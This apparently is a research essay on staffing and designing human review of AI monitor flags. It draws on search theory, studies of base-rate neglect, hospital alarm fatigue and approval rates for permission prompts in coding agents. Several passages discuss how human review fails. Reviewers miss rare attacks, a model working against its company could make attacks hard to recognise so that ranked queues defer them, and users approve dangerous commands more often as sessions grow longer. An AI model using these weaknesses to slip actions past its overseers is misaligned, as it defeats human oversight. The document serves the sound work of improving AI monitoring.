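In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a model from search theory to calculate how long someone should spend checking an AI's work. If a person searches steadily without knowing where the problem is, the chance that they still haven't found it falls exponentially with time. For an attack that takes 30 minutes to find on average, a reviewer has an 81% chance of finding it within 50 minutes. At $2 a minute, that review costs $100, which roughly matches the figures used above.

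The reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. If B is $1 million, the best reading time in minutes is 30 × ln(p × $1,000,000 / $60). This gives 81 minutes for a flag with a 1 in 1,112 chance of being real and 167 minutes for one with a 1 in 64 chance. The filter makes a flag more than 17 times as likely to be real, but only about doubles the time a reviewer should spend on it.

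Because of the logarithm, a displayed PPV that is wrong by a factor of two changes the best reading time by only 21 minutes. Larger errors matter more, and underestimates do more harm than overestimates. By Lijo's formula, a reviewer who underestimates the PPV of the unfiltered queue tenfold loses about $400 per flag, mostly in missed attacks, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about $84 per flag in wasted time. No company can be sure of its PPV, so companies should prefer to show a figure that is too high rather than too low.

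### Why one PPV for every flag can't improve the queue

Few companies could follow these reading times. Even at 50 minutes each, 508 flags would take one person more than ten working weeks. If a company can read only 50, it will find 0.8 attacks on average by picking flags at random, or four if it uses a ranking that puts half of the attacks in the first 50.

When the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the flags matters. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that any change to the scores that keeps their order selects the same cases. The company could double every probability or divide it by a thousand, and the same 50 flags would be at the top. Showing the same PPV for all 508 flags therefore can't improve the order, even if the PPV is perfectly accurate. Showing a separate PPV for each type of flag could improve it, as long as those PPVs ranked the types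 correctly.

Accurate probabilities are still useful for choosing a criterion, a reading time and the size of the budget. If the ranking leaves four attacks among the 458 unread flags, opening one of those flags at random averts about $7,000 of expected harm for $100, so the company is reading far too few flags. The manager who hires reviewers needs to see this figure most, because a reviewer with time for 50 flags can't act on it.

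Engineers often measure a ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of errors, this measure amounts to averaging performance over every possible review budget, so reviewing 80% of cases counts as much as reviewing 5%. They tested two ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to mathematics problems. In one setting, the overall measure showed no clear difference between them, but at a 5% budget one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A company that reads 50 of 10,000 flags should therefore test its ranking at a budget of 0.5%.

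A company that can't open every flag where pdB > c should start with those where pdB/c is highest, rather than ordering them by probability alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers, half of them wrong. Their rule multiplied the risk of an error by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by how much it mattered. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, the rule found about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but about 102 of them were fixable, compared with 43. The researchers set the fixability of each type of error themselves, so the test shows what the rule can do when those estimates are good.

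Their rule also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, which matters more for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. In one run it reached none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to fix. A queue ordered by pdB/c would similarly put off attacks that are hard to recognise, and a capable model working against its company would probably make its attacks hard to recognise. Reviewing some flags at random would protect against this and give the company an unbiased sample for estimating its PPV.

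A more informative flag can both lower c and raise d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated staff checking food-assistance cases before payment. Getting the error rate below the federal penalty threshold typically cost about seven times as much when staff used risk scores alone as when they read, in order of risk, AI flags that named a specific discrepancy. Much of this difference follows from the simulation's assumptions. It gave staff 5 minutes and an 80% chance of success for a flagged discrepancy, but 10 minutes and a 50% chance for an ordinary check of one part of a case. Those figures alone lower the review threshold, c/(dB), by a factor of about three. If AI monitors could produce similarly specific flags, telling reviewers where to look might help them more than telling them how often flags are real.

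### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

An overloaded reviewer might judge cases badly or never reach them. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, measured these failures separately in a simulation where AI agents allocated hospital beds and AI auditors looked for biased decisions. With ample capacity, the auditors reviewed all the biased cases and recognised 81.6% of them. When limited to one review per time step, they reviewed only 65.6% of the biased cases and recognised 85.7% of those. The difference between the two recognition rates was not significant.

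Arslan then had the auditors take the riskiest cases first, with the same capacity. They reached 91.7% of the biased cases, and the share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though the sample was too small to confirm that increase. The auditors were copies of one older model, GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't get tired, so the study is better evidence about how to order a queue than about how people judge cases under pressure.

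Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead assumed that reviewers get worse as they review more actions. His simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. Sending this reviewer all 125 actions in a set let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of them let 42% through. The result follows from the assumed decline, and Turan did not test it on people. But if reviewers tire at all, opening a flag also lowers d for later ones, so a review costs more than the reviewer's wages.

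A company can also shorten the queue by sorting flags by severity, but this doesn't necessarily make the queue better. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an AI system that checked invented financial documents. Their method ranks findings by severity, probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads), although this experiment used only severity. The method cut 10,453 findings to 243 for people to investigate.

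But 220 of those 243 came from a simulator bug that counted hidden system files as missing documents. The researchers also planted errors in 100 sets of documents, and the monitors produced the same pattern of findings with and without them. Sorting by severity reduced the work 43-fold, but it could not recover errors that the monitors had missed. A company that reports only how much it shortened its review queue therefore hasn't shown that the queue still contains the attacks.

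### Telling AI reviewers the error rate

Lijo also tested how reviewers use a stated error rate. The reviewers were AI models, so the results aren't direct evidence about people, but Anthropic and other companies do use models to review flags. Each reviewer checked a short financial brief containing nine figures, at most one of them wrong. Its instructions counted each figure checked as 3 minutes of work and an uncaught error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

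When Lijo stated the true rate, the reviewers followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked everything, and from 10% upward all of them did. Hardly any checked only some of the figures, although a single check caught about a third of the errors. An accurate rate therefore changed what these reviewers did, mostly by moving them from checking nothing to checking everything.

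Lijo then told reviewers that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. Of 40 reviewers, 29 checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs did when reviewers knew the true rate. The false rate stopped most reviewers from looking for errors, but it didn't make them worse at recognising them, since they corrected every error they looked at. In a further test, Lijo warned reviewers to treat claims about the error rate as unverified. Of 40 reviewers, 26 noted that the 3% rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

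## Base-rate neglect, or mistaking a flag for a verdict

Reviewers who believe flags too readily have the most to gain from seeing a PPV beside each one. The best-known form of this mistake is base-rate neglect, or judging how likely an attack is from the flag while giving too little weight to how rare attacks are. Psychologists have documented it since the early 1970s, mostly in students and doctors. It is less clear how often reviewers of AI flags would make this mistake, because they see far more false alarms than the people in the classic experiments did.

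### Different routes to the same wrong number

Suppose 10 transcripts in a million contain an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless transcripts. The chance that a flagged transcript contains an attack is then about 0.09%, because the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts for every 9 attacks it catches. A new reviewer who knows these rates might still put the chance at 90%, which is the share of attacks that the monitor catches.

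The reviewer may have neglected the base rate. Someone who treated attacks and harmless transcripts as equally common would estimate about 99%, and someone who gave the rarity of attacks a little weight would estimate somewhat less. Or the reviewer may have confused sensitivity with PPV, taking "the monitor flags 90% of attacks" to mean "90% of flags are attacks". Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. It is the same mistake as concluding that nearly all university graduates are surgeons because nearly all surgeons went to university.

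Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, looked for such errors in 1,773 answers that 500 people gave to 19 problems of this kind. When the problems used percentages or probabilities, 17% of the answers were right, 10% repeated the sensitivity, and 6% the base rate. In 12%, the answer was the share of all cases that had both the condition and the warning sign, which for a monitor would be the share of all transcripts that are flagged attacks. More than half of the answers fitted none of these patterns, so no single mistake explains why people get such problems wrong.

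People can also react to evidence too weakly, which psychologists call conservatism. A flag from the invented monitor should multiply the odds of an attack by 90. A reviewer who knows how rare attacks are but multiplies the odds only tenfold will put the chance at about 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 1,112.

A reviewer who treats a flag as real may simply be cautious, because a flag that is almost certainly false can still be worth checking. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) compare this kind of choice to avoiding a tree that might hide a predator, even if 95 out of 100 such trees have been safe.

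Displaying the PPV would correct a reviewer who neglects the base rate or confuses it with something else, but the cautious reviewer would learn nothing new from it. A company therefore can't tell from reviewers' actions alone whether they need the display, and has to ask them what they believe.

### How doctors read a positive test

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made base-rate neglect famous with short written problems. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) describes one in which participants read five sketches of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, then estimated the chance that each person belonged to one of the professions. In another, participants read about a graduate student called Tom W. and judged which subject he was most likely studying. They went by how well he matched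 their stereotype of each field and ignored how many students each field had. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a transcript that resembles the popular idea of a scheming AI.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School a question about a test result. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of respondents gave this answer, and 45% said 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby asked 25 Stanford students the same question, 12% said 2% and 56% said 95%.

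The question never stated the test's sensitivity, so people who answered 95% can't have been repeating it. They probably reasoned that if 5% of healthy people test positive, then 5% of people who test positive are healthy. The answer of 2% is right only if the test catches every case, and a less sensitive test would make the right answer even lower.

In his 1982 study, David Eddy did state the sensitivity. He told American physicians that 1% of women screened had breast cancer, that a mammogram detected 80% of cancers and that it gave a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer would test positive, as would about 95 of the 990 without it, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. According to the Association for Psychological Science, about 95 out of 100 physicians estimated that chance at around 75%. Their estimate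 is close to the 80% sensitivity, which suggests that many committed the inverse fallacy.

Some professionals treat a positive result as conclusive. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study of AIDS counsellors advising low-risk clients. Most of the counsellors assured clients that false positives never occurred, and half said that a low-risk person who tested positive was certain to be infected.

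Medical training doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. In 2014, Manrai and colleagues put the Harvard question to 61 doctors, students and other staff at a single hospital. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of them answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Greenspun, 2015) quotes the researchers as saying that 27 people answered 95%. They made up 44% of the group, almost the same share as in 1978.

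These studies gave people all the numbers and tested whether they could combine them. Doctors at work usually have to estimate the base rate themselves, and so do people who review AI flags. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues therefore asked 553 American primary care clinicians to read descriptions of four patients and estimate the probability of disease before any test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They then compared these estimates with the published evidence.

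| Condition | Before the test: clinicians' median | Before the test: evidence | After a positive result: clinicians' median | After a positive result: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Much of the error was in the clinicians' estimates before the test. A positive mammogram should multiply the odds of breast cancer by between 13 and 33. A clinician who starts at 5% and updates correctly will end up between 41% and 63%, so the median answer of 50% is about right for that starting point. But the starting odds were roughly twenty times too high. Clinicians like these didn't neglect the base rate, but they used the wrong one.

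The clinicians made a different error with the heart patient. Their starting estimate was again too high, but they also treated an exercise test that should have doubled or nearly tripled the odds as if it had multiplied them by about 21. They underreacted to negative mammograms, after which their median estimate stayed at 5%, when even from that starting point it should have fallen to about 1% or less. The same people can therefore overrate an alarm and learn too little from its absence.

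The mammogram result is probably the most relevant to AI monitoring, because no company knows its base rate of attacks and few reviewers will have heard even a guess. A reviewer who assumes that one transcript in a thousand contains an attack, and who updates perfectly, will put the chance that a flag is real at about 8%. If the true rate is one in 100,000, that estimate is about 90 times too high. This reviewer needs a better estimate of the base rate rather than training in probability.

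Deliberate caution may partly explain the clinicians' estimates. Morgan and colleagues suggest that doctors overestimated the probability of infection because they often, and appropriately, prescribe antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely. Of the 553 clinicians, 72.5% would have given antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". But caution can't explain everything. The researchers asked for probabilities as well as treatments, and the clinicians' median answer was also 95% on a version of the Harvard question that involved no patient. In the data that Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage analysed, estimates were lower when the stakes were high, although the correct answers tended to be lower too.

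### Koehler's critique

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He read the experiments, including the one with lawyers and engineers, as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight. They give a base rate more weight when they have learned it from experience, when they can think of it as a frequency, and when it is reliable and more informative than what they know about the individual case.

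Later data support him on this point. In the percentage problems that Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage studied, when the right answer was 10 percentage points higher, people's estimates were about 4 points higher on average. Even the estimates of people who got the answer wrong tended to move in the right direction. And in the Stanford repeat of the Harvard question, 12% of students answered 0.1%, which is the base rate, so they gave the test result no weight.

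Koehler also questioned whether the supposedly correct answers were right. They come from Bayes' rule, which gives the right answer only if its assumptions hold, and experimenters often didn't check them. The 2% answer to the Harvard question assumes that the patient was picked at random from the population, but doctors mostly test people they already have some reason to think are ill. Similarly, the invented company's figure of 1 in 1,112 applies to a flag picked at random, so a reviewer who opens the top flag in a good ranking should expect better odds. The figure also rests on a guess about how common attacks are, so a reviewer may be right to give it less than full weight.

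People can also answer wrongly because they misread the question, as Kahneman and Tversky (1982) acknowledged. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults and found that clearer wording produced more correct answers even when the numbers stayed the same. The improvement came mainly from a more efficient description of the numbers, which tied each one clearly to its group, hinted at the arithmetic needed and used simpler language. If a company tells reviewers about a "1% false positive rate", they may misread it to mean that 1% of flags are false.

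Koehler's last complaint was that the problems were artificial. Real base rates are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and in some situations people can ignore them without harm. A reviewer can do so when a transcript leaves little doubt. If what the agent did is 100,000 times as likely in an attack as in harmless work, a flag from the invented monitor has about a 99% chance of being an attack. If attacks were ten times rarer, the chance would still be 90%, and the reviewer should escalate either way. The base rate matters much more when the evidence is weaker. If a summary contains details that are only 50 times as likely in an attack, the chance is about 4%, but a reviewer who ignored the rarity of attacks would put it at 98%.

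*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a published response, called Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. In his reply, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, Koehler noted that his commentators agreed that there was no simple, general fallacy, and that it was more useful to find out when people give base rates more or less weight.

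He was right that neglect is usually partial, but for very rare events even partial neglect leads to large errors. Before the monitor runs, the odds against an attack at the invented company are about 100,000 to 1. Suppose a reviewer gives these odds half their proper weight by using their square root, about 316 to 1. After a flag, the reviewer will put the chance of an attack at 22%, about 250 times too high. The same half weight applied to a disease that affects one person in ten would produce a much smaller error.

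### Learning the odds from experience

The most important objection to applying these studies to people who review AI flags is that most participants read some numbers once and gave an answer. A specialist who reads 50 flagged transcripts a week will read hundreds within a few months, and may find that every one is harmless. They don't have to calculate how often flags are real, because they can remember how earlier ones turned out.

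People seem to handle probabilities differently when they learn them from experience than when they read them in a written problem. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues asked participants to imagine two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with the colours reversed. A coin toss decided which bag was in use. Participants saw 12 chips from it, one at a time, and after each chip revised their estimate of the probability that it was the mostly red bag. The experimenters then told them which bag it was and repeated the procedure. In experiments like this, people revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern called conservatism. Kahneman and Tversky later turned the task into a short written problem with a single answer, and concluded that people neglect base rates.

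Lejarraga and Hertwig think the change in method explains much of the change in results. They compared 163 older experiments with 30 by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants received feedback in 56% of the older experiments and in none of the later ones. The median number of responses per person fell from 77.5 to 3. The comparison doesn't prove that learning caused the change in results, and they mention another possible cause. Random error pulls estimates toward the middle of the scale, which can look like conservatism in one task and base-rate neglect in another.

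Stronger evidence comes from direct comparisons, in which some participants read a gamble's possible payoffs and their probabilities, while others learn about the gamble by drawing samples from it. A 2004 study by Hertwig and colleagues helped establish that the two groups choose differently, a finding known as the "description–experience gap". A 2018 meta-analysis found that the gap was about 19 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. People who read the probabilities chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, while people who drew samples chose as if they gave them too little.

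Researchers have found a similar gap in how people judge test results, which is a different task from choosing between gambles. Armstrong and Spaniol's *Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results* (2017) compared the two ways of learning about medical tests in younger and older adults. As the title indicates, people understood the results better when they had experienced the probabilities. In studies of this kind, participants gain that experience by seeing a series of representative cases instead of a statistical summary. Sirota and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2021 paper by Schulze and Hertwig, as experimental evidence that people who reason well from experience can struggle with the same kind of problem when it is described in words.

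Cosmides and Tooby offer an evolutionary explanation. A hunter can't observe that today's hunt in the north canyon has a 25% chance of success, but can remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts there succeeded. This count is easy to update after the next hunt, shows how much evidence it is based on, and can be divided later, for example by season. A reviewer can use the same kind of memory, whether or not the mind evolved to work this way. Remembering that none of the last 200 flags about borrowed passwords was an attack gives the reviewer a direct estimate of the PPV for that type of flag, without a formula.

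Experience teaches the right odds only if people find out what happened. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the clinicians who had finished training had practiced for a median of 11 years, but their estimates were about as inflated as those of doctors still in training. Poor feedback may be part of the reason. Most of the clinicians would have prescribed antibiotics for a urinary infection that the patient almost certainly didn't have. The patient would have seemed well afterwards, and the doctor could easily have counted this as a cure. Likewise, a reviewer who never hears what investigators found after an escalation may go on believing that most of their escalations were attacks.

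Experience can also mislead reviewers because they may never see a rare event. After reviewing 500 randomly chosen flags from the invented company's monitor, about 64% of reviewers would have seen no attacks. Those reviewers would no longer overrate flags, but they might conclude that flags are never real, when about one in 1,112 is.

### Which reviewers are likely to overrate a flag

The evidence comes from doctors, students and members of the public, so applying it to people who review AI monitoring flags is an inference. It suggests that specialists who read flags every week and learn how they turn out are the least likely to overrate them. People who know the monitor mainly from a description are at greater risk of doing so.

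New reviewers are in this position. They may have read that a monitor caught 91% of the subtle attacks in a test, as Anthropic reported of one of its monitors, but have no experience to weigh against that number. Previous experience may also make the problem worse. Morgan and colleagues suggest that some of their clinicians gave high estimates because they worked with sicker patients than average. Similarly, a reviewer who used to investigate confirmed break-ins, or who trained on transcripts half of which contained attacks, may assume that real attacks are common.

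Occasional reviewers have too few cases to learn from. A developer who receives one alert every three months sees four in a year. Even if all four are false, the developer can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that half of such alerts are real.

Managers who see only escalated cases have a harder judgement to make, because an escalation is much stronger evidence than a flag. In the earlier example, a strict reviewer escalated about 16 of 508 flags, and 39% of those escalations were attacks. The manager is right to take such a case seriously, but treating it as proven would be wrong about six times in ten with the strict reviewer and nearly nine times in ten with the more lenient one. The manager never sees the 492 flags that the strict reviewer closed, and instead gets a detailed account of one suspicious transcript. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage found that people gave higher estimates when a problem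 focused on an individual case than when it focused on the numbers, although the correct answers were about the same.

Overestimating the chance that a flag is real also does the most damage at this stage. A manager who mistakes an escalation for a verdict may withdraw a working model, or blame the engineer who was running it, before anyone has investigated. The same mistake does little harm when a reviewer is deciding which flags to open, as long as the reviewer then reads the transcript with an open mind. At the invented company, a review is worthwhile for any flag with more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being real, so a reviewer who thinks the chance is 90% opens the same flags as one who knows it is 0.09%.

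## Alarm fatigue after many false flags

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop taking flags seriously. This is alarm fatigue, a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after many false ones. Unlike a reviewer who overrates flags, a fatigued reviewer leaves them unopened or closes them after a glance, and so can miss an attack that should be escalated.

Much of the research comes from hospitals, where the problem can kill patients. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the press reported in 2010. A patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

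### Different causes of the same behaviour

Drew and colleagues define alarm fatigue as desensitisation caused by numerous alarms, many of them false or irrelevant. But a reviewer might close flags unread for several reasons. They may have learned that flags are almost always false, and this distrust should grow as the PPV falls. They may be overloaded, which depends on how many flags arrive and how hard each one is to judge. Repetition alone may have dulled their attention. Or they may have correctly decided that other work is a better use of their time.

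These causes need different remedies. Sending reviewers a random half of the flags relieves overload, but it leaves them with as much reason for distrust, because the same share of flags is false. A filter that removes mostly false flags helps with both problems. Displaying the PPV could help only reviewers who distrust flags more than the evidence warrants, such as those who have concluded that flags are never real.

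These causes are hard to tell apart by watching people. Hospitals have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, and little evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. Interviews help a little. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant explained that the record system produced no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". People can evidently disregard alerts without feeling worn out by them.

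### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A nurse complies with a patient monitor by going to the bedside when it sounds, and relies on it by attending to other patients while it is quiet. With an AI monitor, a reviewer complies by opening a flag, and a company relies on it by leaving unflagged transcripts unread.

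In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are real, and reliance only on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms would then make people slower to act on an alarm but no less willing to relax when it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were real. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

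Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms, and right 56% of the time, took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Those with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds, and those whose alarm often missed failures took 0.37. The slow group agreed with 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before they pressed the key. They did worse than students with no alarm, who responded in 0.91 seconds and were better at telling failures from normal readings.

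False alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alarm had sounded, students who expected false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance.

One explanation is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole system more. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made both kinds of error equally visible. Their 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red or green cue, and learned after each image whether they had been right. The green cues were correct 90% of the time throughout, but students relied on them when 95% of red cues were correct and gave them no weight when 75%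 of red cues were correct. The difference in visibility alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The students would have done better if they had copied the cues.

Half of the trials in these experiments contained a target, but attacks are much rarer in AI monitoring. At the invented company, fewer than one flag in a thousand is real, and only one of about 990,000 unflagged transcripts contains an attack. Reviewers might come to distrust the absence of a flag, as the students did, but they could never read all the unflagged transcripts. A loss of compliance would matter more, because the work depends on people to open flags.

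### Alarms on hospital wards

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. True alarms that need no response resemble what computer security calls benign triggers.

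In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward needed action. The researchers measured how long nurses took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff present. They compared this time with how many alarms needing no action the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

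| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

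The modelled response time triples from the top row to the bottom in intensive care and doubles on the ward. But the slowdown on the ward was uneven. After 80 or more pointless alarms, nurses still answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest pointless alarms, while a quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. The nurses seem to have gone promptly to some alarms and left others, though this group contained only 58 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so it can't show that earlier alarms caused the delays.

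The slower response looks less like a lapse because the count covered alarms from the same patient. A nurse who has heard 80 pointless alarms from one child has good evidence that the next one will probably be pointless too. Only 1% of the ward's alarms needed action, below the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring, but the nurses still typically came within about ten minutes. This may be because an alarm could mean that a child's life was in danger, and looking through the door took seconds.

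A larger study at the same hospital suggests that the nurses chose well. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that 38 nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and they were quicker when no family member was with the child. The study's first author took the quick responses as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

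Part of this difference may come from how the researchers classified alarms. In the 2015 study, an alarm needed action if it led to, or should have led to, treatment or a consultation. If the later study used the same definition, fast responses may have made some alarms count as needing action, because a nurse who arrives quickly has more opportunity to treat something. Nurses also got a little slower with each hour of their shift, which skilled prediction doesn't explain and which looks more like tiredness.

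Reviewers of AI flags usually have less context than the nurses did. The nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor", but the nurses already knew the patient. A developer who receives an alert from OpenAI learns the type of concern but may know nothing about the session behind it. The developer can't choose well between alerts without first looking up the records, so ignoring some of them is riskier than it was for the nurses.

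### Workload and repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effect of overload from desensitization over time. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings overall, so that rate had little room to fall further.

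Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given reminder, so two more would roughly halve that chance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders.

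Ancker and colleagues found little sign that reminders became less effective with time alone. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a fall, possibly because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so familiarity may dull attention in some settings.

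Dismissing a repeated reminder can be sensible. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Many had presumably already considered the question and knew the answer. The researchers didn't check which overrides were right, so their data can't separate careless dismissals from informed ones.

If the same pattern holds for AI flags, companies should avoid asking reviewers the same question repeatedly. For example, if an agent uses one borrowed password in 40 tasks, the monitor could raise one grouped flag instead of 40 separate ones. But a group of 39 harmless cases and one attack could look harmless, so the grouping software would need to separate out cases where the agent used the password differently.

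### What fewer alarms achieve

There is little evidence that removing pointless alerts makes hospital staff pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. This drop could have happened without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50 and override 86%.

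A fall in the override rate therefore doesn't show that attention has recovered. To show that, researchers would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change. Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts into tiers and using software to suppress some of them. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that these approaches are feasible, which doesn't establish that they make patients safer.

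When alarm fatigue goes unrelieved, staff sometimes disable the alarms, which ends the overload but also removes every true alarm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mostly negative effects. In some cases, staff found the fatigue unsustainable and deliberately disabled or avoided alarms.

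### Approving AI agents' commands

The closest evidence from AI concerns permission prompts in coding agents. Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before running many commands or changing files. Unlike flags, these prompts appear for whole classes of commands, whether or not anything looks suspicious. But users who answer them see a long run of harmless cases, as reviewers of flags do.

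Anthropic said in its February risk report that it suspects its own employees approve these commands too casually. It judged that even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the user's request were likely to succeed. Most users had also set the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

Anthropic has since published approval rates for users in general. They accepted 93% of prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval is more revealing. People do push back when they have a substantial decision to consider, and a single routine command seldom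 gives them one.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

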